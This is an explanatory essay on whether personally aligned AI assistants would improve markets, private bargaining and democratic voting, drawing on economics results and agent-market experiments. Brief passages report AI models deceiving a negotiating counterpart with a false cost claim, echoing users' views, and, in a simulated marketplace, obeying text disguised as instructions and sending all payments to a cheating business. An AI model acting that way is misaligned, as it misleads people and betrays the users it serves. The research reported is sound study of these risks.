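# Personally aligned AI assistants and collective decision-making: the case for them and the objections

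## What is a personally aligned assistant, and what would count as deciding better together?

A personally aligned assistant is an AI system that learns the aims of one user and advises or acts for that user within legal limits. The user is the assistant's principal, economists' term for a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Such assistants book travel and answer email, but some advocates argue that if everyone had one, markets would price more of what people care about and democratic governments would learn more about what citizens think. Critics doubt that an assistant can learn enough about its user or stay loyal, and they doubt that loyal service to individuals adds up to good choices for a group. Collective decision-making here means any process by which many people's choices settle a shared outcome, including markets, private agreements, votes and public deliberation.

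### What the assistant does

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study led from Google DeepMind, defines an assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. The definition describes a function and sets no level of skill, so an assistant that sends the wrong email is malfunctioning but still an assistant. If a user wants a restaurant table for the evening, for example, the assistant might ask about cuisine and location, check the calendar, search the web, offer some options and fill in the booking form. Because it must meet the user's expectations as well as follow the instruction, it should check in before trying anything the user would find surprising.

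The argument about collective choice concerns assistants that serve a single user, rather than a family, a small firm or any customer. Such an assistant learns what the user wants, gives advice, negotiates with other parties and takes action, sometimes without asking each time. When it speaks, negotiates or votes in the user's place, it is called an AI delegate.

Developers have mostly trained each language model on pooled ratings from people paid to judge sample answers, so every user gets the same defaults. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "tyranny of the crowdworker", because the feedback typically comes from fewer than 100 people who follow guidelines that a few developers wrote. Pooling also reduces variety. If seven in ten raters like blunt answers, a model trained on the majority view is blunt with everybody.

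An ordinary language model computes *p*(next word | preceding words), the probability of each possible next word given the text so far. In the version of personalised alignment that Kirk and colleagues describe, the model computes *p*(next word | preceding words, user), so two people who type the same question can get different answers. The information about the user may be explicit, such as stated preferences, ratings and uploaded documents, or the system may infer it from how the person writes.

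A developer could instead align a model to rules that a community has chosen. Gabriel and colleagues favour principles that result from a fair process of social deliberation and that people actively endorse. Such a model will sometimes refuse a user's request because it breaks the community's rules. A developer can also combine the two approaches by letting a personal assistant adapt to its user within limits set by the public.

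Researchers have not settled what counts as a user's "aims". They have proposed aligning assistants with users' instructions, intentions, observed choices, informed preferences, interests or values. These don't always match. For example, people click on links that do them no good, so their choices can differ from their interests. Kirk and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that personalised alignment gives users what they would endorse on reflection.

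### Personal agents in late 2026

Several companies now sell or give away assistants that come close to this definition. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026 and later in the UK. The Week's profile, *Muse*, reports 11 million downloads in the US and Canada. Meta says that Muse can take an open-ended goal, plan the steps and negotiate for the user. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* gives two of the company's examples, selling a car for more and lowering a bill. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* notes that Muse also remembers earlier conversations and makes suggestions without being asked.

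Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet to paying US subscribers in October 2026. It watches the user's connected apps and sends a morning briefing. It also carries over memory and preferences from the user's existing account, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. OpenAI has a rival product called dots. Google is adding a mode to Gemini that calls businesses and completes purchases under a spending cap, according to a brief notice from Newsroom America.

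None of these products can act without limits. Muse needs the user's approval to send an email or complete a purchase. Duet will not trade stocks or move money between accounts even if the user agrees, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*. Approval is a weaker check than it looks, because people who must confirm every small step may start confirming by reflex. Meta's own executives described this risk to reporters, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), so Muse lets low-risk tasks run once the user has authorised them.

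Most of what the public knows about these agents comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic admits that Duet can misjudge urgency and is weaker at personal tasks such as booking tickets, according to The Standard's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*. Eastern Eye's *Meta is bringing its AI shopping assistant Muse to the UK*, citing Reuters, says Meta employees who tested Muse before release reported more serious problems, including a message with incorrect bank balances. Meta replied that most of the problems came from a bug it has since fixed. The advertised tasks are nearly all private errands, and a lower bill, for example, benefits the user at the expense of the company that sent it. These tasks show that an assistant can act for one person, but they are little evidence of whether many assistants can help people decide something together.

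### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, which are costs or benefits that one party's action places on others who did not agree to it.

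Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that the model is sharply increasing political polarisation and changes nothing. The system does what Mark wants, so direct alignment holds, but social alignment fails. In a second version, the polarisation dismays Mark. Direct alignment now fails too, because the goal he gave the system was too narrow. The code is the same in both cases, so an observer would have to know what Mark cares about to tell them apart.

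A personal assistant could produce the same split on a small scale. If a user asks for a tennis court "whenever I might want one", the assistant might reserve every free evening slot at the public courts for a month. That would delight the user but leave the neighbours unable to play.

Korinek and Balwit hold that social alignment requires a system to weigh benefits and harms as society would. This allows for some people to lose. Firms hurt each other when they compete, for example, and society allows it because consumers gain. Korinek and Balwit concede that society often has no settled view. People may agree that option A beats both B and C but never agree on how to rank B against C. A system then counts as socially aligned if its choices do not contradict the rankings that people generally agree on. This test is modest, so a loyal assistant can pass it and still do a wide range of things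 that many people would object to.

Personal assistants also complicate the scheme because they split the role of operator. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls the system, but Meta builds Muse and the user gives it instructions. Gabriel and colleagues therefore count four parties (assistant, user, developer and society) and call a system misaligned when it disproportionately favours one at another's expense. This includes technology that lets a user dominate others, manipulates the user for the developer's benefit, or unduly limits the user's freedom for a collective goal. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses the economics of delegation to reach a similar conclusion. Misalignment can come from badly specified objectives, from information that one side lacks, or from conflict among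 the people the system affects, and progress on one of these does not guarantee progress on the others. Better engineering could give every user a transparent assistant with the right objective without resolving the conflict between users.

### The benefits, risks and bounds of personalisation

Kirk and colleagues divide the effects of personalised models into those on the user and those on society. The user may finish tasks faster, get more useful answers, feel more in control of the system and find that it respects their values. They may also have to spend effort giving feedback, become dependent on the system or emotionally attached to it, be profiled and lose privacy. The benefits for society include better service for people whose dialects or disabilities current models handle badly, a wider range of values in what models produce, and higher productivity. The harms include unequal access,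 polarisation, malicious use and displaced workers.

The taxonomy's benefits and risks are hard to separate because one property often produces both. Users are prone to rely too much on a very useful assistant. They are also more likely to confide in an assistant that seems to understand them, which puts more of their privacy at risk. The risks also depend on how the assistant learns about its user. Inferring traits from behaviour makes profiling more likely, while learning from explicit ratings does more to reinforce the user's existing selection of views. The taxonomy draws on research about social media, recommender systems and earlier language models, and it does not rank the items by likelihood or severity.

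The proposed limits come in three tiers, and a lower tier cannot override a higher one. The top tier is the law, which prohibits some content for everyone, such as child abuse material and incitement to genocide. Below that, each developer sets its own policy, so one company might permit a model with far-left or far-right values while another permits only centrist ones. Users decide everything else, such as style and reading level.

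These tiers suit harms that someone can recognise in a single output. They do less about polarisation, which Kirk and colleagues themselves say arises when individual effects accumulate. Millions of assistants could each stay within the law, the developer's policy and the user's wishes, and together still leave the public agreeing on fewer facts than before.

### The argument in four premises

The case that personally aligned assistants would improve collective decisions needs four claims to hold.

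1. Many collective failures arise because people cannot cheaply state, combine and act on what they want.
2. An assistant can learn what its user wants.
3. The assistant will serve those wants, neither altering them nor serving someone else.
4. Better service to each person adds up to better outcomes for all.

Premise 1 is about transaction costs, the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement. Ten thousand people under a flight path may each lose a little sleep, but none of them loses enough to make it worth organising the rest and approaching the airport. If assistants did that work for almost nothing, the residents and the airport might settle the matter by private agreement, which economists call Coasean bargaining, after Ronald Coase. On this argument, an externality exists only where the affected people have not agreed, so making agreement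 easy would remove it. Assistants with only direct alignment would then bring about socially aligned results.

Korinek and Balwit instead hold that social alignment problems typically arise from conflicts between individual and group goals, and they look to norms, laws, taxes and impact assessments for remedies. They also note that letting the people harmed charge a fee is equivalent to taxing the harm and paying them the proceeds, which is similar to a bargain. How strongly premise 1 supports the argument depends on how many failures come from the time and effort needed to reach agreement, and how many come from opposed interests that no amount of talking would reconcile.

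Premise 2 implicitly involves two steps, since the principal has to work out the goal and then convey it. Korinek and Balwit illustrate a failure at the second step with a man who tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m. and wakes his boss instead of his brother Jonathan. More context would prevent that mistake, but it would not obviously help a user who has not yet decided what they want.

Premise 3 can fail in two independent ways. An assistant might nudge its user towards wants that are easier to satisfy, or it might leave those wants unchanged but steer the user's purchases towards its maker's partners.

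The argument depends most on premise 4, which has had the least direct defence. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), which its publisher labels a rough research note, proposes AI tools that brief people before a decision, coach them through hard choices and warn them about choices they are likely to regret. It argues that people often decide with too little information or under pressure, and that many costly mistakes could be avoided, such as signing a contract without reading the fine print or adopting a policy without understanding its incentives. That is plausible for mistakes, but Forethought concedes that people can fully endorse decisions that are bad for the world. It says only that it is "inclined" to think decisions that are better by people's own standards are better overall. If a factory owner decides after careful reflection to pollute a river, that is not the kind of mistake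 these tools would catch.

### Four standards of "better"

The word "better" in premise 4 can refer to at least four standards, and an assistant could make a decision better by one standard and worse by another. Suppose 100 households must decide whether to close their street to cars. Forty would each gain something they value at £30, and sixty would each lose something they value at £10.

The street should close by the standard of economic efficiency, since the gains total £1,200 and the losses £600. Assistants could also arrange for each household that gains to pay £18 and each household that loses to receive £12, which would leave all 100 better off. Korinek and Balwit describe this kind of efficiency as one of several social welfare functions. It adds up consumption regardless of who gets it, whereas a function named after the philosopher John Rawls measures welfare by the position of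 the worst-off.

Faithful representation means that the outcome reflects what the group's members want and think. A simple vote keeps the street open by sixty to forty. The vote doesn't measure how much each household cares, but measuring that by how much money each one offers also distorts the result, because a poor household that cares intensely about the closure might be able to offer only £5.

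Some of the households' disagreements are about facts, and on those, deciding better means getting the facts right. Perhaps the sixty object because they believe the detour would add ten minutes to every drive, when it would add two. An assistant that faithfully reports its user's opinion carries that error into the vote. If it instead votes on the correct figure without asking the user, it may improve the decision, but it casts a vote the user never chose.

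The last standard is legitimacy. A decision is legitimate if the way the group reached it gives people good reason to accept it, even when it went against them. Gabriel and colleagues apply a version of this standard when they ask that the principles governing AI come from fair deliberation. If AI delegates settled the street's future overnight, with payments that left every household better off, some residents would still object that nobody had held a meeting.

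## How could personal assistants make markets and private agreements work better?

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the people affected by an externality could often settle it themselves. If a polluter gains less from polluting than its neighbour loses, the neighbour can pay it to stop, and both end up better off. *Information Asymmetry and the Coase Theorem Fallacy* gives the usual conditions, which are that the law defines and protects property rights and that bargaining costs little or nothing. The parties then reach the efficient outcome whoever holds the right at the start, a result economists call the Coase theorem.

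Bargaining is rarely that cheap, but some advocates of personal assistants think AI could cut the transaction costs to almost nothing.

### Krier's proposal

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier imagines that everyone has a highly capable agent that can negotiate with millions of others in a split second. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He suggests that with such agents, legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies. In his view, governments fall back on bans and uniform rules because nobody can afford to negotiate exceptions and because, as Friedrich Hayek argued, planners cannot know what each household cares about.

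One of Krier's examples is a delivery truck whose route passes the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent broadcasts a price for bringing diesel fumes into the street. The truck's agent works out whether it is cheaper to pay a "clean air fee" to the family and its neighbours or to take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the residents' agents can drop the price to zero for her. A ban on diesel vehicles could not easily distinguish between these trips. Krier would apply the same idea to London neighbourhoods that close their roads to through traffic at certain hours, so that a taxi could pay to drive through.

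Another example is a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area. Today the outcome depends on who has more influence over the planning authority. Krier proposes that the developer's agent find the price at which every homeowner would agree. If the developer is willing to pay the homeowners that much, the project goes ahead, and otherwise it does not.

Krier distinguishes economic negotiations, where willingness to pay determines the result, from democratic ones, where each person has equal weight regardless of wealth. He treats delivery routes as an economic matter and "neighborhood character" as a democratic one. But his housing example puts a price on neighbourhood character, so the boundary is unclear even in his essay. A group would have to decide whether to settle an issue by payment or by vote before any agent could start work, and people who expect to lose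 under one method will argue for the other.

The state keeps several jobs in this scheme. If the haulage company refuses to pay the agreed fee, a court has to make it pay. Krier also excludes some risks from bargaining, such as engineered pandemics, because a person who wants to release a pathogen isn't interested in negotiating.

### One hundred residents and a noisy firm

Suppose a firm has the legal right to run a noisy machine. It gains $900 from running it, and the noise costs each of 100 residents $12, or $1,200 in all. Stopping the machine would create a surplus of $300, and both sides would be better off if the residents paid the firm between $900 and $1,200 to stop. But if contacting the residents, agreeing on shares and collecting the money costs $5 a head, bargaining costs $500. That is more than the surplus, so the two sides make no deal and the noise continues. If assistants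 reduce the cost to 5 cents a head, bargaining costs $5, and a deal is possible with $295 left to share.

The example also shows why the starting right matters when bargaining is expensive. If the residents had a right to quiet, the firm would have to offer them at least $1,200 for permission to make noise, which it would not do for a gain of $900. The street would be quiet without any negotiation. The law therefore determines whether the street is noisy when bargaining costs $5 per person, but only who pays when it costs 5 cents and succeeds.

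The deal may fail because once the machine stops, everybody gets the quiet, including residents who refused to pay. If all 100 residents share the $905 bill equally, each pays $9.05 and ends up $2.95 better off. Someone who refuses while the rest pay ends up $12 better off. Seventy-five residents paying the full $12 would raise $900, so the deal can survive up to 25 refusals, or 24 if the residents must also cover the $5 of bargaining costs. With more refusals than that, the noise continues for everyone. An assistant loyal to one resident might well recommend refusing, and if all 100 assistants give the same advice, the deal collapses.

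Assistants could easily arrange a contract that binds nobody unless all 100 residents sign. Anyone who refused would then go without the quiet, so nobody could free-ride by refusing. But the residents would still have to agree on how much each pays. A resident who suffers $12 of harm could claim to suffer only $4 and offer no more than that, and the others would have no way to check.

### Why cheaper bargaining does not make people honest

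Economists have studied this difficulty for decades, beginning with the simplest case of one buyer and one seller. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, suppose that each side knows what an object is worth to itself but not what it is worth to the other. They ask whether any bargaining procedure can meet four requirements:

- Each side does best by reporting its value honestly, if it expects the other to be honest.
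- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- No outsider adds money.

They prove that no procedure can meet all four if the two values are independent, each could fall anywhere within a range, and the ranges overlap. The proof covers every procedure because any equilibrium of any bargaining game has the same outcome as some scheme in which both sides report their values and have no reason to lie. The result would still hold if two assistants exchanged a million free messages.

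For example, suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of their value plus $25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of theirs plus $8.33. A seller who values the object at $40 asks for $51.67, and a buyer who values it at $60 offers $48.33. They don't trade, although a trade would have created $20 of value.

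Trade happens in this game only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other voluntary, unsubsidised procedure would produce larger total gains on average. Seven in sixteen worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the traders still capture about 84 per cent of the possible gains. For all worthwhile trades to happen, an outsider would have to contribute at least $16.67 per negotiation, which is as much as those trades would gain per negotiation on average.

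The theorem's conclusion does not always hold. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay. Economists still treat private information as a serious obstacle to agreement, as *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) does for deals such as mergers, labour contracts and patent negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply chains, notes that in theory any inefficiency left after a quick agreement comes from information and has little to do with the mechanics of bargaining.

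The problem gets worse when many people must all agree. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a group that can make a change only if every member accepts it. Each member privately knows how much they would gain or lose from the change. If these values are independent, then under very mild conditions the probability that the group accepts a worthwhile change goes to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, everybody knows that the change is worthwhile, and the group still almost never makes it.

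The noise example shows why. Suppose the noise does each resident between $2 and $22 of harm, with an average of $12, and only the resident knows the figure. A resident who claims $2 pays at most $2, and one low claim among 100 barely affects whether the group reaches $900. In the extreme case, everyone claims $2, the group collects $200, and the noise continues. Easier bargaining makes it practical to include more people in a negotiation, but unanimous agreement is harder in a larger group. Krier imagines 10,000 residents whose agents form a coalition in a nanosecond and name a price for accepting a factory's pollution. The agents could find each other that fast, but the residents would still have reasons to misstate how much the pollution harms them.

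Gresik and Satterthwaite, in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, find that the loss from private information shrinks as more traders join a well-designed market. A seller who asks too much for a common bicycle will lose the buyer to another seller, whereas a homeowner whose consent is essential has no competitor. Assistants are therefore more likely to make a market for bicycles efficient than to get a whole street to agree.

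Assistants could reduce the problem of private information by making public the facts that someone can verify, such as a child's asthma diagnosis. It is harder to see how they could verify how much a resident dislikes an ugly building. Krier suggests using cryptographic methods to communicate preferences without exposing personal data, but these methods would protect false claims as well as true ones.

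Another option is to make participation compulsory. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that earlier researchers had found efficient procedures that gave people reason to be honest and needed no subsidy, but some people could expect to lose by taking part. A government can compel those people to participate, while the parties to a private bargain have no such power. Some of the failures that Krier blames on the cost of negotiation may therefore need a tax or a binding vote even when negotiation is free.

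### The bargaining club and the tax on claims

Krier anticipates that one homeowner might demand an absurd price and block the deal for the whole street. He proposes that the residents form a voluntary "bargaining club". Each homeowner privately enters the minimum they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. If the developer accepts, every homeowner receives the same price. Krier claims that homeowners then do best by entering their true minimum, because a higher figure would not increase their own payment and might make the deal fail.

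Whether this is true depends on how the club sets the common price, which Krier does not specify. Suppose three households would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the project is worth $150,000 to the developer. All three must agree, so the common price has to be at least $30,000 each. If everyone is honest, the club asks for $90,000 and the developer accepts. But if the third household claims $45,000, the club asks for $135,000 and the developer still accepts. That household gets $15,000 more than it would have by being honest, though it risked losing the deal by claiming more than $50,000.

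Other rules would make honesty each household's best strategy, but they have drawbacks. The developer could offer each household a fixed $25,000, take it or leave it. The third household would refuse and the project would fail, even though the $75,000 on offer is more than the $60,000 the three households need in total. Alternatively, the club could pay each household the highest amount it could have claimed without preventing the deal. The payments would then be $100,000, $110,000 and $120,000, a total of $330,000 for a project worth $150,000, so an outsider would have to provide at least $180,000.

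The club works better if the developer doesn't need every plot. If two of the three plots were enough, the developer could buy from the two households with the lowest claims and pay each of them what the third had claimed. Neither seller could then raise their price by exaggerating. But the third household would still have to live next to the building.

As a further safeguard, Krier proposes a tax on the compensation people say they would need, modelled on an idea of the economist Arnold Harberger. A homeowner who claims to need $10 million to consent would have to pay a percentage of that sum every year. This would quickly deter absurd claims, since even a 1 per cent tax would cost that homeowner $100,000 a year. Ordinary exaggeration is harder to prevent. The table gives the expected gain or loss for a year, after tax, for a household that would really accept $30,000, if a developer can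 always proceed by paying the claimed price. In this example, there is a 12 per cent chance each year that a developer would pay $20,000, a 10 per cent chance that one would pay $30,000, and an 8 per cent chance that one would pay $40,000.

| Annual tax on the claim | Claims $20,000 | Claims $30,000 (honest) | Claims $40,000 | Best claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$1,400 | −$300 | +$400 | Too high |
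| 10% | −$3,200 | −$3,000 | −$3,200 | Honest |
| 20% | −$5,200 | −$6,000 | −$7,200 | Too low |

A household does best by stating its true price when the tax rate equals the yearly chance that a developer would pay that price. This chance differs from house to house, so a single rate would lead some households to overstate their price and others to understate it. Households would also be taxed on sincere attachments. At 10 per cent, an honest household pays $3,000 a year to keep a view that nobody has offered to buy. A family with little cash might have to state a lower price and accept a building it strongly dislikes.

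Krier also wants any coalition that blocks a project to compensate those who lose out, such as renters who face higher rents because fewer homes get built. This would give a voice to people whom planning disputes often ignore. But it would also change who initially holds the right, since neighbours would have to pay for a veto that used to be free. Renters, too, would have reason to overstate their losses.

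### Starting rights and wealth

Krier accepts that agents cannot decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. He calls this a constitutional choice. He would begin with the rights courts have developed over centuries and leave any changes to democratic politics.

He also argues that who holds the right at the start affects more than who pays. A poor farmer might sell a rich factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now, even if the pollution does him great harm. People also tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would have paid to get it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. In the noise example, residents who could afford only $5 each would raise $500, so the firm would keep its machine running. If they instead owned the right to quiet, they might refuse to sell it for less than $12 each, and the firm would have to stop,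 however easy it was to bargain.

To reduce inequality, Krier suggests that governments provide basic agents to people who cannot afford them, much as they provide public defenders, through vouchers or a universal allowance of computing power. He also points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. These measures would help poor people get an agent but would not give them more money to bargain with. A free agent could tell a truck's owner how much a poor family wants clean air, but if the owner has the right to use the street, the family would still have to pay him to give it up. Krier's democratic negotiations would avoid this problem by giving everyone equal weight, which is one reason the boundary between payment and voting matters so much to his proposal.

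### Search, congestion and useful friction

Many of the possible benefits arise in ordinary transactions rather than in disputes between neighbours. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues that presents no new data, observes that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. An assistant could gather many quotes at once, or start negotiating for a summer rental eighteen months ahead. People often settle because they run out of time to haggle, but an assistant could keep negotiating because it mainly uses computing power.

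Better search would also change what sellers find profitable. For example, many people choose phone contracts that do not suit their usage, and phone companies profit from the mistake. An assistant that compared contracts with its user's phone use could prevent this. Companies would then have more reason to offer what customers want and less reason to spend money on persuasion.

Sellers will respond, though. Large price differences remain online, even though many economists expected the internet to eliminate them by making comparison easy. Shahidi and colleagues note that lower search costs can even raise prices when products differ. If an assistant finds the one flat that suits its user perfectly, the landlord can charge more because no other flat is as good. Sellers may also hide their real prices in more sophisticated ways, such as by moving part of the price into fees that are hard for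 an assistant to compare. And if assistants reveal what their users are willing to pay, sellers can set a different price for each person. Assistants may therefore hold information back, which brings back the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite described.

Easier communication can also cause congestion. AI makes it easy to write a tailored cover letter, so employers receive far more applications and spend more time sorting them. Shahidi and colleagues cite research in which algorithmic writing help made individual jobseekers more likely to be hired. Each applicant therefore has good reason to use such help, but when everyone does, employers may find it harder to pick the right candidate.

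Part of the trouble is that effort used to show how much people cared. If a tailored letter takes an evening to write, an applicant probably won't send one to an employer they have little interest in. Once it takes seconds, the employer can learn almost nothing from it about the applicant's interest. The noisy firm has the same problem. When complaining cost $5, the firm could assume that anyone who complained minded the noise at least that much. At 5 cents, it may hear from people who barely notice the machine, and it will need another way to distinguish them from residents who cannot sleep.

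Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to deliberately restore some of the friction that assistants remove. A social network might charge for each post, for example, to discourage people from flooding it. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents for each page they collect. Platforms can choose where to add such fees.

Personal assistants could help people get information without revealing that they want it. A job applicant may be afraid to ask about maternity leave in case the employer draws conclusions from the question. If all applicants' assistants routinely asked every legally permitted question, the employer would learn nothing about an applicant from the questions asked. Each assistant could then pass on only the answers its user needs.

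Assistants could also make better matching systems practical. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure called deferred acceptance, in which one side of a market makes proposals and each participant on the other side provisionally holds the best offer received until no proposals remain. It produces stable matches, meaning that no two participants would both prefer each other to the partners they got. The proposing side also has no reason to misstate its preferences, a guarantee that Krier's bargaining club lacks. But everyone has to rank many options, and few people have the patience for that. An assistant could draft the ranking from a written description of what its user wants, if it has understood the description.

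### Experiments with markets of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents trade with each other. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistants act for customers and other agents act for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The assistant had to search for suitable businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay for one.

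Bansal and colleagues valued an order at twice the average price of the items if it included every item and extra the customer required, and at nothing otherwise. The customer's gain was this value minus the price paid. They compared the total gain with the best possible total and with the results of simpler ways of choosing. Even when assistants had to write their own search queries, the commercial models did better than choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without checking for extras. When the researchers supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. The agents evidently learned details from their conversations that the listings left out.

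In the larger restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from. This counts against the claim that assistants will search exhaustively where people cannot.

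The assistants also tended to accept the first offer they received, so a restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. Across models, the first offer won between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and the third almost never did. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, although in their mildest case, GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, the figures were 60 and 13.3 per cent, a 4.5-fold advantage.

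Some businesses in the experiment also tried to cheat with fake awards, invented reviews or text disguised as instructions to the customer's assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much more vulnerable, and the disguised instructions often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business.

These results come from 2025 models trading in an invented market where no agent learned from earlier purchases, so newer assistants may do better. The market also had no neighbours or pollution. It tested whether assistants can find and buy what a customer wants, which is much easier than getting a whole street to agree.

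Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) later tested bargaining with private information directly in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, running 15,000 negotiations among five AI models from 2025. Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum, and they had up to ten rounds to agree. When the buyer's maximum was above the seller's minimum, the models reached agreement in 86 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model and its role. That is far better than the nine in sixteen in the uniform example, but the two figures are not directly comparable, partly because many of these buyers had maximums well above the seller's minimum.

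Exaggeration was profitable in these negotiations. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, compared with about twice for the other models, and then made concessions until the buyer agreed. It captured 77 per cent of the gains as a seller and still completed 95.6 per cent of the possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as a buyer and got the smallest share of the gains and the fewest deals. The instructions encouraged every model to open aggressively, so the experiment does not show how assistants would bargain without that encouragement. Newer models can also mislead. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 that contains a false claim about costs.

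## How could personal assistants make democratic decisions better?

When a large group cannot reach a unanimous bargain, it can vote instead. A vote can bind the people who lose, but it collects very little information from each person. Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), compares a ballot to a restaurant menu. A kitchen could cook far more dishes than it lists, but the chef has no time to discuss each diner's detailed tastes, so the restaurant offers a few dozen standard dishes. Voters usually get two options, and occasionally four or five.

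Schneier and the AI researcher Tantum Collins call such places "lossy bottlenecks". A channel is lossy if part of the message is lost on the way. Someone with a yes-or-no opinion on each of ten issues could hold any of 1,024 combinations. A vote for one of two parties reduces these to two options, and it doesn't show which issues the voter cares about most.

Schneier imagines a phone that uses its owner's views to vote continually in their name on issues large and small. He cautions that the phone would hold intimate data, that people would still need to deliberate with each other, and that nobody has a clear route from today's parliaments to such a system. He called the idea science fiction in 2023, but researchers have since tested parts of it.

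### A majority that loses on every issue

A paradox named after the political scientist Moisey Ostrogorski shows how much a party vote can hide about voters' views on individual issues. Two parties, X and Y, take opposite sides on three issues, and each voter backs the party they agree with on more of them. *Voting paradoxes and referenda* describes an electorate with three groups of 20 per cent and one of 40 per cent. The table shows which party each group agrees with on each issue.

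| Group | Share of voters | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | X | X | Y | X |
| B | 20% | X | Y | X | X |
| C | 20% | Y | X | X | X |
| D | 40% | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Support for Y's position | | 60% | 60% | 60% | X wins, 60 to 40 |

If X treats its victory as approval of its whole programme, it will enact three policies that 60 per cent of voters oppose.

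Such a complete reversal is rare. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* puts its likelihood below 2 per cent for three issues and a large electorate, and near zero for four issues. But those figures cover only elections in which the winner holds the minority position on every issue, and a party can easily win while holding the minority position on some. If group D agreed with X on issue 1, for example, X would still win the election while holding the minority position on the other two issues.

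Separate votes on each issue would enact all three of Y's positions. But groups A, B and C would each lose on two of the three issues, so 60 per cent of voters would prefer X's whole programme to the result. This reversal is known as Anscombe's paradox. Collecting more opinions therefore doesn't determine which outcome is better. Assistants could also report how much each group cares about each issue, but the electorate would still need a rule for weighing how strongly people hold a view against how many people hold it.

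### Adviser, spokesman and delegate

An assistant could help at three points in a democratic decision. As an adviser, it informs its user, who then votes. As a spokesman, it submits the user's view to a consultation that officials read before they decide. As a delegate, it votes or bargains for the user on its own. In the dispute over closing a street to cars, an adviser might tell a household that the detour is shorter than it thinks. A spokesman might write to the council that someone in the house cannot walk to the bus stop. A delegate would cast the household's vote. The user can question bad advice, and an official can ask about a strange letter, but a delegate's mistaken vote counts as much as any other.

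An AI assistant that advises a voter doesn't add options to the ballot, but it may help the voter choose better among them. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) reviews early evidence on whether chatbots are fit to give this advice. When researchers made models choose between fixed survey answers, some models leaned libertarian and progressive. When people asked questions as they normally would, models such as ChatGPT usually gave carefully balanced replies and disclaimed any political opinion. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a chatbot look more partisan than its users would find it.

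Even a slight bias matters if many people consult the same adviser. If ten million voters used the same assistant and it tipped one in a hundred of them towards the same party, it would move 100,000 votes. Summerfield and colleagues also warn that models make false statements and tend to express views the user is likely to share, and they cite experiments in which talking to a chatbot shifted people's political opinions. A balanced reply has a drawback too, because a voter who asks which party best matches her views wants a definite answer, as she would get from a voting-advice website such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat.

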